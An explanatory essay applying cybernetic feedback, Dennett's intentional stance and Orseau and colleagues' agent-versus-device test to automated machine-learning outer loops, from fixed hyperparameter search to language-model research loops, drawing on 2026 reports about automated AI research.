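# Are fully automated machine-learning loops agents? Four formal criteria applied

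## What an automated outer loop is and what is being asked of it

Machine learning means fitting a program, called a model, to data instead of writing its rules by hand. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong that output is. The training of one model is the inner loop. The outer loop is the process around it, in which someone or something chooses what to train and how, reads the result, and decides what to keep or try next.

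Researchers long ran most of the outer loop themselves, with some help from software. By 2026, some outer loops run for days with no person taking part in their decisions. Such a loop keeps making changes that raise a score, and people readily describe it as trying to raise the score. Whether it is an agent with a goal, in a testable sense, depends on the criterion. Four criteria are exact enough to apply to real loops, though they may disagree: feedback control, the intentional stance, a definition in terms of causal models, and a numerical measure of goal-directedness.

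The choice of a learning rate shows how the two loops divide the work. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each parameter a step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, written η, sets the length of the step, so the new value of a parameter θ is θ − η × (slope of the loss at θ). In a toy model with a single parameter and the loss θ²/2, the slope at θ is θ, so each step multiplies θ by 1 − η. The ideal value of θ is zero. With η = 0.1, fifty steps bring θ down to about half a per cent of its starting value. With η = 0.001, θ is still at 37 per cent after a thousand steps. With η = 2.5, each step multiplies θ by −1.5, so it swings further from zero every time.

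The inner loop cannot correct a bad learning rate η, because gradient descent changes only the parameters θ. No formula gives the right rate for real networks, so the outer loop has to find one by trial. It trains a model at each of several rates, measures each model's performance on data held out from training, and ranks the models by this validation score. The search rule is the part of the outer loop that determines the next experiment from past results. Engineers say that such a program "chooses" a learning rate, without claiming that it has a mind.

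### Four kinds of outer loop

Fixed search is the simplest kind of outer loop. A person lists the values to try, say 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, or has a random-number generator draw them. The program trains one model per value, records each validation score and returns the model that scored highest. Because the list is complete before the first run, the program uses the scores only to choose the final model, and a bad score at 0.1 doesn't affect whether it tries 0.01.

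In model-based search, each score helps determine the next experiment. After a few starting runs, the program fits a statistical model to the settings it has tried and their scores. For any untried learning rate, the statistical model gives a predicted score μ and an uncertainty σ. The program then ranks the candidates with a formula, commonly μ + κσ, where the programmer sets the constant κ according to how much exploration seems worthwhile. Suppose κ is 2 and the predictions are 85 ± 1 for a rate of 0.003 and 82 ± 3 for a rate of 0.03. The formula gives 87 and 88, so the program trains next at 0.03, which has a lower predicted score but is uncertain enough that it could turn out much better. The program adds the new result to its data, refits the statistical model and repeats until the budget runs out.

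Population-based training trains many models at once and changes their settings during training. Twenty models might start with twenty different learning rates. At regular intervals, the program compares their validation scores, replaces the parameters and settings of the worst models with those of the best, and perturbs the copied settings, for instance by multiplying the learning rate by 0.8 or 1.2. Training then continues, so the final model is the product of training at several learning rates in turn. The outer loop changes the inner loop partway through training, whereas a fixed search would wait for training to finish.

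As Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, note, older methods of this sort also select by measurement, but usually within a fixed space of parameters or model designs. A search over learning rates will never propose a new loss function. The language-model research loop removes that restriction, because a language model can write code and so can rewrite the training program itself. In its basic form the cycle goes like this:

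1. The language model reads a log of earlier trials and proposes a change, such as a different learning-rate schedule or an extra layer.
2. It edits the training script accordingly.
3. The surrounding software runs the script for a bounded time.
4. A separate evaluation program, which the language model cannot edit, returns a score.
5. If the score beats the best so far, the software commits the edit, and the next trial starts from the new script. If not, it rolls the script back to the last committed version.
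6. Either way the software adds an entry to the log, with the idea, the score and any error message, and the cycle begins again.

The system that Ning and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University follows this scheme closely. They ran it on three tasks. The aim of the first, Parameter Golf, is to build a language model that fits into 16 megabytes, trains in ten minutes on eight graphics processors and predicts held-out web text in as few bits per byte as possible. The loop started from a public leaderboard entry at 1.0810 and reached 1.0722 after 900 trials, an improvement of 0.81 per cent. On the second, NanoChat-D12, which involves training a small language model on a fixed budget, 200 trials raised a benchmark score from 0.1618 to 0.2244. The third task was to train an image classifier to 96 per cent accuracy as quickly as possible, and 97 trials cut the time from 26.4 to 25.1 seconds.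 Once the runs had started, no one picked proposals, edited code, overrode scores or repaired failed trials.

Of the 1,197 trials, the loop kept 45. Another 592 ran properly but didn't improve on the best score, and the rest crashed, overran their budget or broke one of the task's limits. The log makes the failures useful. When Ning and colleagues withheld the record of earlier trials in a control run on Parameter Golf, 200 trials produced 3 improvements, compared with 16 in the first 200 trials of the main run. Each condition was run only once, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In the NanoChat run, the log shows later sessions building on an earlier finding. One session replaced a slow piece of code with a faster one, later sessions used the time saved to train on more text, and the score rose.

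*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer and looser experiment. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, each had eight graphics processors and 104 hours to turn a raw language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, into a general assistant. The campaign cost about $12,000. It raised the model's average on six development tasks from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for the vendor's own finished version. On a second set of questions that the four copies did not know existed, the model scored 48.2 and the vendor's version 47.9. Margins this small, from one campaign, support little more than the claim that the model is as good as the vendor's version, but the loop achieved this without any research advice from people.

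Athanor departs from the six steps by running several experiments at the same time and never rolling back. Every finished model goes into a shared pool, and any of the four copies may start its next experiment from any model in it. Zhou and colleagues still describe the outer loop as "stochastic black-box hill climbing", in which one proposes a recipe, observes a noisy score and keeps the change if the score went up. They argue that a language model does better than a blind hill climber because what it learned in training concentrates its proposals on a small, promising part of the space, and because it can reason about why a change helped. The same prior knowledge also narrows the search. All four copies built on the same public collection of reasoning examples within the first hour and tested few alternatives after that.

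### How far the automation goes

Both systems ran without people, but people had fixed the task, score, rules and computing budget before launch. In Athanor, an operator, "a person or an agent acting for one", sets the goal and the measurement protocol, decides how long the campaign lasts and keeps the machines running. An outer loop and the people or organisation that set its metric and can change it form a composite system. If there is an agent, it is debatable whether it is the software alone or includes them as well.

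No laboratory has reported a loop that also builds its own frame. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still choose what to work on, judge which findings deserve a follow-up, and decide whether to scale up, halt or release a system. The company also sorted the work of its coding agents into six phases, from choosing research directions to communicating findings. Use of the agents grew over the year, but according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), they rarely did high-level planning.

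*The jagged frontier*, a later instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, reports that by October agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent. Two types of task are directly relevant to outer loops. Agents succeeded without help in 79 per cent of cases when monitoring a training run, but in only 35 per cent when launching one. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the technology site ixbt.com, OpenAI's specialists mostly credited people with the central ideas behind two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though one said that an agent had suggested important ideas.

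Anthropic's account is similar. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post of September 2026, introduced a measure of how much of the company's AI research and development AI itself performs. The measure, the R&D Automation Index, uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* sets out:

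- At AL0 AI plays no part.
- At AL3 it does large portions of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4 it "leads", which means that it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5 it would identify a problem, determine what work the problem needs, develop and test a solution and deploy it, all without human involvement.

Anthropic put 26 per cent of its work at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It put more than 90 per cent at AL3 or above and found no measured area at AL5.

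The loops of Ning and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues would be hard to place on this scale. They run from launch to finish without a supervisor, which is more than AL4 requires, but they don't meet AL5's requirement to identify their own problem. A loop can run fully automatically within a research programme that people direct.

The precise percentages in these company figures could easily be off. A Claude-based agent catalogued the 15,000 tasks behind Anthropic's index, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, so Anthropic used its own model to help measure how much it relies on that model. The one outside check comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which examined Anthropic from August to October 2026 with access to internal data and staff. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR concluded that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by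 assisting researchers, and that it cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic had the right to redact, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. The claim that people still direct the whole process is better supported, since both companies and METR agree on it, and a company eager to impress would have some reason to claim the opposite.

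### A running example

Real loops are complicated, so a simple invented one makes the four criteria easier to compare. Suppose a loop receives a series of tuning problems, each with a new dataset and eight candidate settings, such as eight learning rates. For each problem, the loop must return one candidate. The best candidate is the one that would have the highest validation score if all eight were trained to the end. Over 1,000 problems, the loop returns the best candidate 900 times, while picking at random would return it about 125 times.

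All 100 misses have the same cause. Training eight models to the end takes a lot of compute, so the loop's code includes an early-stopping rule that compares the scores after the first tenth of the training time and drops the lower half of the candidates. On one problem in ten, the candidate that would have finished best is in that lower half. For example, a candidate with a low learning rate might rank sixth at that point with a score of 41, although it would have reached 88 by the end. The rule drops it, and the loop returns a candidate that finishes at 86.

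This is the only kind of mistake the loop makes. Given the same problem and early scores, it will drop the same candidate again, and anyone who reads the code can predict which candidates a given set of early scores will eliminate. The example does not specify the search rule. Someone may have listed the eight settings in advance, or a statistical model or a language model may have proposed them, and the record of hits and misses could be the same in each case.

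### Three questions that are easy to run together

People who ask whether automated research is "agentic" may be asking whether the whole loop is an agent, whether a model inside the loop is one, or whether a model the loop produces is one. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Consider a fixed search over learning rates for a program that learns to play chess. The search tries each learning rate on a list and compares the results at the end, so it makes no choices in any interesting sense. The resulting chess program may well count as an agent on some criterion, but that would not make the search an agent.

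In Athanor, we can ask at each of the three levels whether the system there is an agent. The loop consists of four copies of Claude, the shared record, the evaluation program and the software that runs the jobs. The model inside the loop is Claude Opus 5.5. The product is a retrained Qwen model. We can reasonably ask about the product too, because the starter code that Zhou and colleagues supplied includes training in interactive environments, where a model practises acting over several steps.

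The loop also lasts longer than any one session of the language model inside it. In the system of Ning and colleagues, each session ends after a set number of actions, and the next starts from a fresh view of the log. Zhou and colleagues keep the state of the research outside the language model so that they can resume or replace a session without losing progress. If a goal persists over a run of several days, something has to carry it from one session to the next. That might be the log, the instructions, the evaluation program, or dispositions that every copy of the same language model shares.

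Even persistence, which looks like a mark of agency, can come from outside the model. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent rewrite a statistical tool, typically for 50 to 200 rounds, to make it more accurate and easier for a language model to interpret. They told the agent not to pause and ask whether it should go on, and when it stopped anyway, the software automatically sent it the word "Continue." Someone who saw only the sequence of edits would not know that this message was part of the reason the agent kept going.

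The use of the word "agent" in product names and company reports does not settle any of the three questions. Anthropic counted about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, and OpenAI counts in "agent-workdays" of eight hours of continuous operation. Here "agent" means a language model with access to tools that works through a task of several steps. The label describes how engineers set the system up, and nobody checks before applying it whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects, or whether assuming a goal helps to predict what it does. Nor does the lack of the label show that a system fails the criteria. Vendors do not call model-based search an agent, but it might still meet one of them.

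The same goes for the word "objective". Zhou and colleagues express their loop as a formula whose objective is the model with the highest underlying capability. They add that no one can observe this capability directly; the four copies of Claude see only benchmark scores. The formula therefore describes what the designers want from the loop. It would be the same whether the loop itself pursued capability, the score, or nothing at all.

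## Feedback control: does the loop correct itself by its results?

The oldest of the four criteria is whether a system uses the results of its actions to correct them. It depends only on how the system behaves, not on the objective its designers wrote down. The criterion comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and its classic statement is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to wartime work on a predictor for anti-aircraft guns, which had to forecast where an aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

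### A classification of behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues describe an object by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, and leave its internal structure aside. W. Ross Ashby, another early cybernetician, likewise asked what a thing does rather than what it is, as Nahas recounts in *Organisms as Agents* (2025). This approach suits outer loops because the criterion applies in the same way whether the search rule is a formula or a language model.

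The classification narrows in four steps:

1. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. The flight of a thrown stone is passive.
2. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. A torpedo that steers towards its target qualifies. A clock does not, since its hands are not moving towards any particular final state.
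3. Purposeful behaviour is feedback-governed, or "teleological", if signals from the goal modify it while it is under way. A snake strikes too fast for this, and nothing the frog does can alter the strike once it has begun.
4. Feedback-governed behaviour is predictive if the object responds to where its goal is going to be. An amoeba merely follows a source, whereas a cat runs to where the mouse will be.

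"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" admits that its definition of purpose is vague, because it depends on whether behavior can be interpreted as directed at a goal. The paper keeps the definition because it fits voluntary action, in which someone who lifts a glass of water chooses to drink, not to contract certain muscles in a certain order. Feedback is a stricter notion that can be tested by experiment. The paper means negative feedback, in which the error between the present state and the goal controls what the object does next, and the correction works against that error. Positive feedback adds to whatever is already happening.

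Negative feedback can also fail by overcorrecting. A machine that steers towards a moving light may turn too far, correct too hard the other way and swing wider each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass to their mouths.

Gradient descent behaves this way. In the earlier toy model, the slope equals the distance from the ideal value, so each step corrects in proportion to the error, and too high a learning rate produces the widening swings. The inner loop is therefore a feedback system regardless of the outer loop around it. Whether the outer loop is also a feedback system depends on how it chooses experiments.

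### The outer loop as a controller

Engineers divide a control system into a controller, the process it controls, and a sensor. In an outer loop, the search rule is the controller, the training run is the process, and the evaluation program is the sensor, with the validation score as its reading. Only information has to travel around this circuit. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early survey of cybernetics, makes the same point about organisms and machines in general.

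Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the settings of successive experiments and y₁, y₂ and so on for their scores. The search rule is then a function f:

xₙ₊₁ = f(x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ)

Engineers call a loop open if f ignores every y, and closed if some change in an earlier score would change the next setting. One can test this by stopping the loop partway, altering an earlier score while holding everything else fixed, including any random numbers, and checking whether the next experiment changes. If a language model proposes the experiments, its output may vary from one call to the next, so the test would have to compare many proposals made with the real score to many made with the altered one.

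For negative feedback, the scores must push the choice of experiments towards better results, and it isn't enough for the choice to depend on the scores. A program that used the last digit of each score to seed a random-number generator would pass the test for dependence but wouldn't correct itself.

A fixed search fails this criterion while it runs, because its list of experiments is complete before the first score comes back. Rosenblueth and colleagues mention a machine that someone sets to hit a luminous object even though it cannot sense light. Similarly, any aim a fixed search has came from the person who wrote the list. Its final choice does depend on the scores, but it runs no further experiments based on that choice, so no later result can correct it.

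Model-based search meets this criterion. In the earlier example, the formula gave a learning rate of 0.03 a value of 88 and a rate of 0.003 a value of 87. If a run at a rate near 0.03 had scored worse, the predicted score for 0.03 might have been two points lower. The formula would then have given 0.03 a value of 86, and the next run would have used 0.003.

Population-based training also passes. It is the closest of the four to a torpedo that steers on its way, because it makes corrections during training. The scores determine which settings are kept and perturbed, although the perturbations themselves are random and don't depend on the scores.

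In a language-model research loop, scores influence the next proposal through both the log and the training script. The log seemed to matter in the control run of Ning and colleagues, but even a model that ignored it would start from code that earlier scores had shaped. Scores can still have little influence at particular points. When the four copies of Claude in Athanor all chose the same training data early on, prior knowledge probably influenced the choice more than any measurement did.

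The running example meets this criterion even if someone wrote down its eight settings in advance, because the early scores determine which four candidates go on training. However, the loop can't correct its one kind of mistake, which is dropping a good candidate too early. A closed loop can correct only the errors its sensor registers, and this loop doesn't measure a candidate's final score once the early-stopping rule has dropped it. It therefore receives no information about the 88 that the dropped candidate would have scored.

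### Which loops predict

The 1943 paper uses "prediction" to mean extrapolating through time, and it distinguishes orders of prediction. A cat makes a first-order prediction when it foresees the path of a mouse. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target makes a second-order prediction, because they must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Model-based search predicts scores, which is a slightly different sense of the word. In a search for one learning rate, the statistical model forecasts the score an untried rate would bring. This is like foreseeing where the stone will land when the target is stationary.

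In population-based training the target can move, because the learning rate that works best early in training may be too high later. The method follows the target as the amoeba follows its source, copying whatever scores best now without forecasting what will do best later. The early-stopping rule in the running example has the same weakness. It ranks candidates by their present scores, so it drops one that scores 41 now but would later reach 88. A rule that extrapolated each candidate's learning curve would be predictive in the paper's sense and might have kept that candidate.

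A language model can plan several experiments ahead. In the NanoChat run, later sessions took advantage of an earlier session's faster code, although the sequence of edits doesn't show whether the model foresaw this when it wrote that code. The keep-or-discard rule limits such planning because it rolls back every edit that doesn't immediately raise the score, including an edit that would help only in combination with another. Athanor never rolls back, so a preparatory step can remain in place even if it scores badly.

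Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, distinguish control by errors from control by causes. A centre in a cow's brain triggers heat production when the temperature of the blood falls, so it acts only after an error has occurred. Cold air on the skin triggers the same response earlier, before the blood cools. Conant and Ashby consider error control inferior because it always leaves some variation in the outcome. An outer loop that learns only from scores has the same limitation, since it has to train models with bad learning rates to find out that they are bad. A language model that recognises a familiar kind of dataset and starts from a learning rate that usually suits it can avoid some of those training runs.

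### Holding a value and seeking a maximum

A thermostat subtracts its reading from a set point, say 20 degrees, heats if the difference is positive, and stops when the difference reaches zero. Ashby also described regulation as keeping variables within limits. Nahas reports that at a 1952 conference, Ashby compared an organism's self-regulation to keeping a ship's dials within a certain range.

Outer loops rarely have a known target score. The aim is the highest possible score, and nobody knows in advance how high that is. When the loop in the running example returns a candidate that scores 86, nothing in its data shows whether 86 was the maximum or two points short of it. This is a difficulty if the margin of error has to control the loop's behaviour, because the loop has no access to that margin.

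Control engineers handle the same difficulty with a method called extremum-seeking control. Let f(x) be the output at setting x, with its peak at an unknown setting. The controller adds a small oscillation, a·sin(ωt), to its setting, so the output is roughly f(x) + a·f′(x)·sin(ωt), where f′(x) is the slope. It multiplies this output by sin(ωt) and averages over a full cycle. The first term averages to zero and the second to a·f′(x)/2, so the average is positive if the peak is at a higher setting and negative if it is at a lower one. The controller shifts x in proportion to this average and settles where the slope is zero.

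When a system seeks the peak of its output, the slope is in effect the error, and zero is its set point. The system can therefore have a goal state without a target value for its output. However, the slope is also zero at lower peaks, so the system may settle on one of those. An outer loop compares separate scores instead of measuring a slope, but it also settles when its search rule proposes nothing better. Where it settles depends on which changes the rule can propose as well as on the score. A search over learning rates stops at a point where a loop that can rewrite the training code might still find improvements.

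The examples in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) suggest that seeking a peak counts as pursuing a goal. The paper classes the amoeba's behaviour as feedback-governed without supposing that the amoeba has a set point for the strength of the stimulus. Still, the source of the stimulus is a definite object that the amoeba can reach, and "the highest possible score" isn't an object or an event. The three closed loops pass if a peak counts as a "relatively specific goal", which seems reasonable. If the criterion requires a known margin of error, they fail, at least until someone gives them a target. Real tasks often combine a fixed target with a peak. In the image-classification task of Ning and colleagues, 96 per cent accuracy was a fixed requirement, and the loop then made the training time as short as it could.

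### Must a good search rule contain a model?

Conant and Ashby offered a proof, the good regulator theorem, that a controller needs a model of what it controls. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* notes that cognitive scientists have cited it as mathematical support for the importance of internal models. If the theorem held for outer loops, every good search rule would have to contain a model of its training runs.

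In Conant and Ashby's theorem, a system takes each state s with a fixed probability, and a regulator makes a response r. The state and the response together determine an outcome z. The regulator succeeds if the entropy of the outcomes, H = −Σ p(z) log p(z), is as low as it can be. Entropy measures how scattered the outcomes are, and is zero when the outcome is always the same. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest regulator that reaches this minimum always responds to a given state in the same way. They call such a regulator a model because it maps each of the system's states to a response.

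Suppose that cold and mild days are equally common, and that a house stays at 20 degrees if the heater runs on cold days and not on mild ones. The entropy of the outcome, H, is then zero. If the heater came on only every other cold day, the house might be at 12 degrees one day in four, and H would rise to about 0.81 bits. The proof shows more generally that a regulator that responds to the same state in two ways, with different outcomes, can always lower H by more often choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome. If both responses lead to the same outcome, it can drop one of them without changing H.

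This is a much weaker claim than the paper's title. Conant and Ashby accept that some optimal regulators are not models, and call those regulators unnecessarily complex. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, also objects that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, and that it defines a model so loosely that a regulator which merely copied its input to its output would qualify. Using entropy to judge outer loops is a further problem, because entropy measures how consistent the results are, not how good they are. A loop that always returned the worst of the eight candidates would have zero entropy in the rank of its choice.

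Wentworth repairs the theorem by replacing low entropy with high expected utility, and then gives four conditions under which a regulator really must store a model:

- It makes optimal decisions.
- Its information arrives in stages, so that it has to keep some of it for later.
- It keeps as little information as it can without losing optimality.
- Later information can set it so many different problems that any difference in what it believes about the system would matter for at least one of them.

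Its memory must then be equivalent to the full probability distribution over the system's state, given its observations. Outer loops meet the second condition but usually not the others. No one has shown that their search rules are optimal, and a log of every past trial holds far more information than the minimum needed. A loop that tunes for one score on one dataset also faces too narrow a range of problems to need a complete model. A model often helps, which is why model-based search exists. But population-based training can improve its scores without a statistical model of them, and the theorem gives no reason to think it contains an implicit one.

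More recently, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) kept the slogan but changed its meaning in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. In their version, an observer chooses a "good set", the states of agent and environment that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set has a non-empty part that the system never leaves once inside. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates consistently as it acts and receives signals. This interpretation may be trivial, though. A doorstop that keeps a door open qualifies, with one belief that never changes. Their example at the other extreme is a detective who rules out suspects as the clues come in.

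Outer loops differ in how much they use their results to guide the search. Let the good set be all states in which the best score on record is at least 85. A loop that never deletes its best result cannot leave this set after entering it, whatever its search rule, so even a fixed search is a good regulator here. In a model-based search, each new score changes the model's predictions, and those predictions determine the next experiment. Virgo and colleagues conclude, contrary to Conant and Ashby, that a designer has no general reason to start by building a model.

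### Is the criterion too broad?

Thermostats, torpedoes and gradient descent all pass the feedback test, and few people would call any of them an agent. The causal-model definition also tests whether the thermostat would act differently if its actions had different effects. The philosopher Richard Taylor raised this kind of worry about feedback in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He pointed out that by the 1943 definition of behaviour, a perfectly static object "behaves" if the things around it move. The 1943 paper also left "correlation" undefined, and in the ordinary sense two things are correlated if they merely stand in some mutual relation. Taylor also argued that one cannot identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

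That last point applies to outer loops. A fixed search always ends with its list exhausted, and a hill climber always ends where its proposals run out. Either could serve as the "final condition", but we choose a high score instead because we know what the designers wanted. Even when we correctly find feedback, we can still describe the loop's goal in more than one way. On all 1,000 problems, the loop in the running example returns the best of the four candidates that survive early stopping. The feedback test is equally consistent with saying that the loop seeks the best of all eight candidates and misses one time in ten, or that it seeks the best of the four and never misses.

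*Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply to Taylor the same year, widened the class further. According to Nahas, they now admitted passive purposeful behaviour, such as that of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. The 1943 paper had excluded such things by requiring that an object supply its own energy, and had used an ordinary roulette wheel as its example of a device designed to be purposeless. Without that requirement, it is hard to see what excludes a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl.

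Nahas thinks the cybernetic account fails because it cannot distinguish a system's own purposes from those its maker or user gives it. The navy chooses a torpedo's target, and whoever launches an outer loop chooses its score. Even if he is right, the test can still be useful as a minimum requirement. A fixed search that would run the same experiments whatever the results is a poor candidate for an agent on almost any view. For the other three kinds of loop, as for a steam-engine governor, a pass means only that results steer what the system does next.

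The two cyberneticians also objected that Taylor had criticised their account of purpose without offering his own. He accepted this criticism and analysed purpose in terms of belief and desire. He used "belief" broadly enough that a man whose chair collapses under him had a belief about the chair, even if he had never thought about it.

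## The intentional stance: does treating the loop as having a goal help to predict it?

If purpose is a matter of belief and desire, as Taylor proposed, we need a way to tell when a machine has either. In *True believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argued that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them to it reliably predicts what it does. For an outer loop, the test is whether assuming that it wants a high validation score helps to predict its choices.

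### Three ways to predict a loop

Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a system will do, which he calls stances. Suppose someone wants to predict the next step of a model-based search over learning rates. From the physical stance, she would calculate the currents in the processors from the laws of physics, which is possible in principle but infeasible in practice. From the design stance, she ignores the hardware and assumes that the program works as its engineers intended. She then predicts that the program will compute μ + κσ for each candidate rate and train at the rate with the highest value.

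From the intentional stance, she also ignores the program. She works out what the search ought to want and believe in its position, and predicts that it will act rationally on those desires and beliefs. She mainly ascribes to it true beliefs that are relevant to its desires and that it could have formed from its experience. If she assumes the search wants high scores, and a rate of 0.1 has scored badly, she also assumes it believes 0.1 is a bad rate and predicts that it will try something else.

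Dennett placed his view of belief between two others. Realists think having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact about which observers can make good guesses, while interpretationists think it is more like having style. Dennett held that beliefs are objective but can be detected only by taking the intentional stance and checking how well its predictions turn out. This test does not require first finding a stored representation of the goal inside the system.

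Dennett refused to separate systems that really have beliefs from systems that are merely useful to treat as if they did. For him, even a thermostat has a few thin beliefs. If an engineer connects the same mechanism to a water tank, the state that meant "too cold" now means "too empty". The beliefs of a model-based search are almost as thin, since the same program could tune a cake recipe. A language model's beliefs about learning rates are harder to reinterpret, because they affect how it reads error messages, edits code and explains results.

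### When the code is available

People take the intentional stance towards one another because they have no other workable way to predict each other's behaviour. But engineers can read an outer loop's code, and if they can already predict every choice from it, ascribing a goal to the loop seems to add nothing.

Dennett considered an extreme version of this problem. He imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone, and argued that they would still miss patterns in human affairs. Suppose an Earthling overhears a phone call, learns that someone is driving home with a bottle of wine, and predicts that a car will soon pull up outside the house. A Martian can reach the same prediction by tracking every particle, but the Earthling's success would look miraculous to it. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett describes these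 patterns as absorbing "physical perturbations and variations that might as well be considered random". For example, if one road is closed, the driver takes another. In a later essay, *Real Patterns*, he linked the reality of such patterns to compression. A pattern is there if it allows a shorter description of the data than a full listing.

This suggests testing a loop by changing a low-level detail, such as the random seed or the formula, and seeing whether the prediction from the goal still holds. The intentional stance can also save computation. Working out the hundredth experiment of a model-based search from its code would require training the first 99 models, because their scores determine the choice. With the intentional stance, one can predict immediately, though less precisely, that the search will mostly be training near the best rate by then.

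A fixed search has no pattern of this kind, because its list gives every experiment in advance. Ascribing a goal to it can even mislead. If scores fall steadily as a setting is lowered from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001, someone who wanted a high score would be unlikely to use the last run to try 0.0001, but the search does. Ascribing a goal does correctly predict which model the search returns at the end, but so does reading the last line of the program.

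Treating model-based search as having a goal helps more in predicting the whole run than in predicting each choice. In the earlier example, the program trains next at 0.03, although the predicted score is higher for 0.003. An observer who ascribes only a desire for a high score would expect 0.003. She can add a desire to learn about uncertain rates, but to predict the choices correctly she has to give that desire exactly the strength κ, which just restates the formula. She doesn't need the formula to predict the general course of the run, because if an engineer replaced it with another standard one, many individual choices would change but the search should still close in on good rates.

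In population-based training, whether a copied learning rate goes up or down depends on the random seed as well as the code. Whatever the seed, the population tends to move towards settings that score well. Dennett had this kind of pattern in mind, and people describe natural selection as an agent for similar reasons. But the rule "copy the better models over the worse ones" predicts the same drift in about as few words. It also correctly predicts that the method will drop a model that is behind now but would have won later, which one would not expect if the method wanted the best final model.

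The intentional stance is most likely to help predict a research loop that uses a language model. The software around the model is short, and anyone who reads it can predict that a run will stop on time and that the loop will discard a failed edit. They can't predict the model's proposals this way, because those come from a network with so many parameters that nobody can read them as instructions. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that anyone who looked only at the low-level algorithms of such systems would miss their capacities as agents, and that the usefulness of ascribing agency to them is good evidence that they have it. It also considers the objection that a language model may answer different prompts inconsistently, and so might have no stable beliefs to ascribe.

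### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn the choice between stances into a calculation. They leave out the design stance and compare two kinds of description: a device description, which maps inputs directly to outputs, and an agent description, which gives a goal and derives the outputs from it. The code of an outer loop counts as a device description here because it maps past scores to the next setting.

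Both sides start with a probability of one half. After a record of inputs and outputs, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability that the agent descriptions together assign to the recorded outputs, given the inputs, and M_d is the same for the device descriptions. Each is a weighted average. M_d, for instance, is the sum of w_d × d(outputs | inputs) over all devices d, where the weights w_d express how plausible each device was beforehand.

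On the agent side, the observer takes each candidate goal and works out the best action at every step. The agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Nobody knows the error rate ε in advance, so Orseau and colleagues average over all values from 0 to 1. If there are A possible actions at each of T steps, exactly one of them is best, and the system took the best one k times, the record's probability under that goal is

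1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, k) × (1/(A − 1))^(T − k)

Here C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. A weighted average over the goals then gives M_g.

One option for the weights is Solomonoff's prior, which gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. If some program predicts the system correctly, the mixture will eventually predict almost as well, and the total loss from not knowing the program in advance is at most ℓ bits. The drawback is that a program can also contain an interpreter that reads a goal and computes the best action. The device side can therefore imitate any agent by adding a fixed number of bits, and the agent side's advantage can never exceed that number.

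Another option, the speed prior, also penalises computing time, so the imitation incurs a large penalty. But the agent side still isn't penalised for the time it spends planning, and Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent. They suggest counting the length of the goal twice as a possible correction. The verdict can thus depend on a choice about what to count that has nothing to do with the system.

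They tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent side had four goals, one per balloon. The device side had tables that gave a move for each combination of the last move and the kind of cell in front, about 10¹⁴ tables in all, and allowed for random deviations. A prediction made with probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a lower total is better, and a lead of ten bits means odds of about a thousand to one. The paper uses natural logarithms; converted to bits, the results are:

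| Movement of the triangle | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
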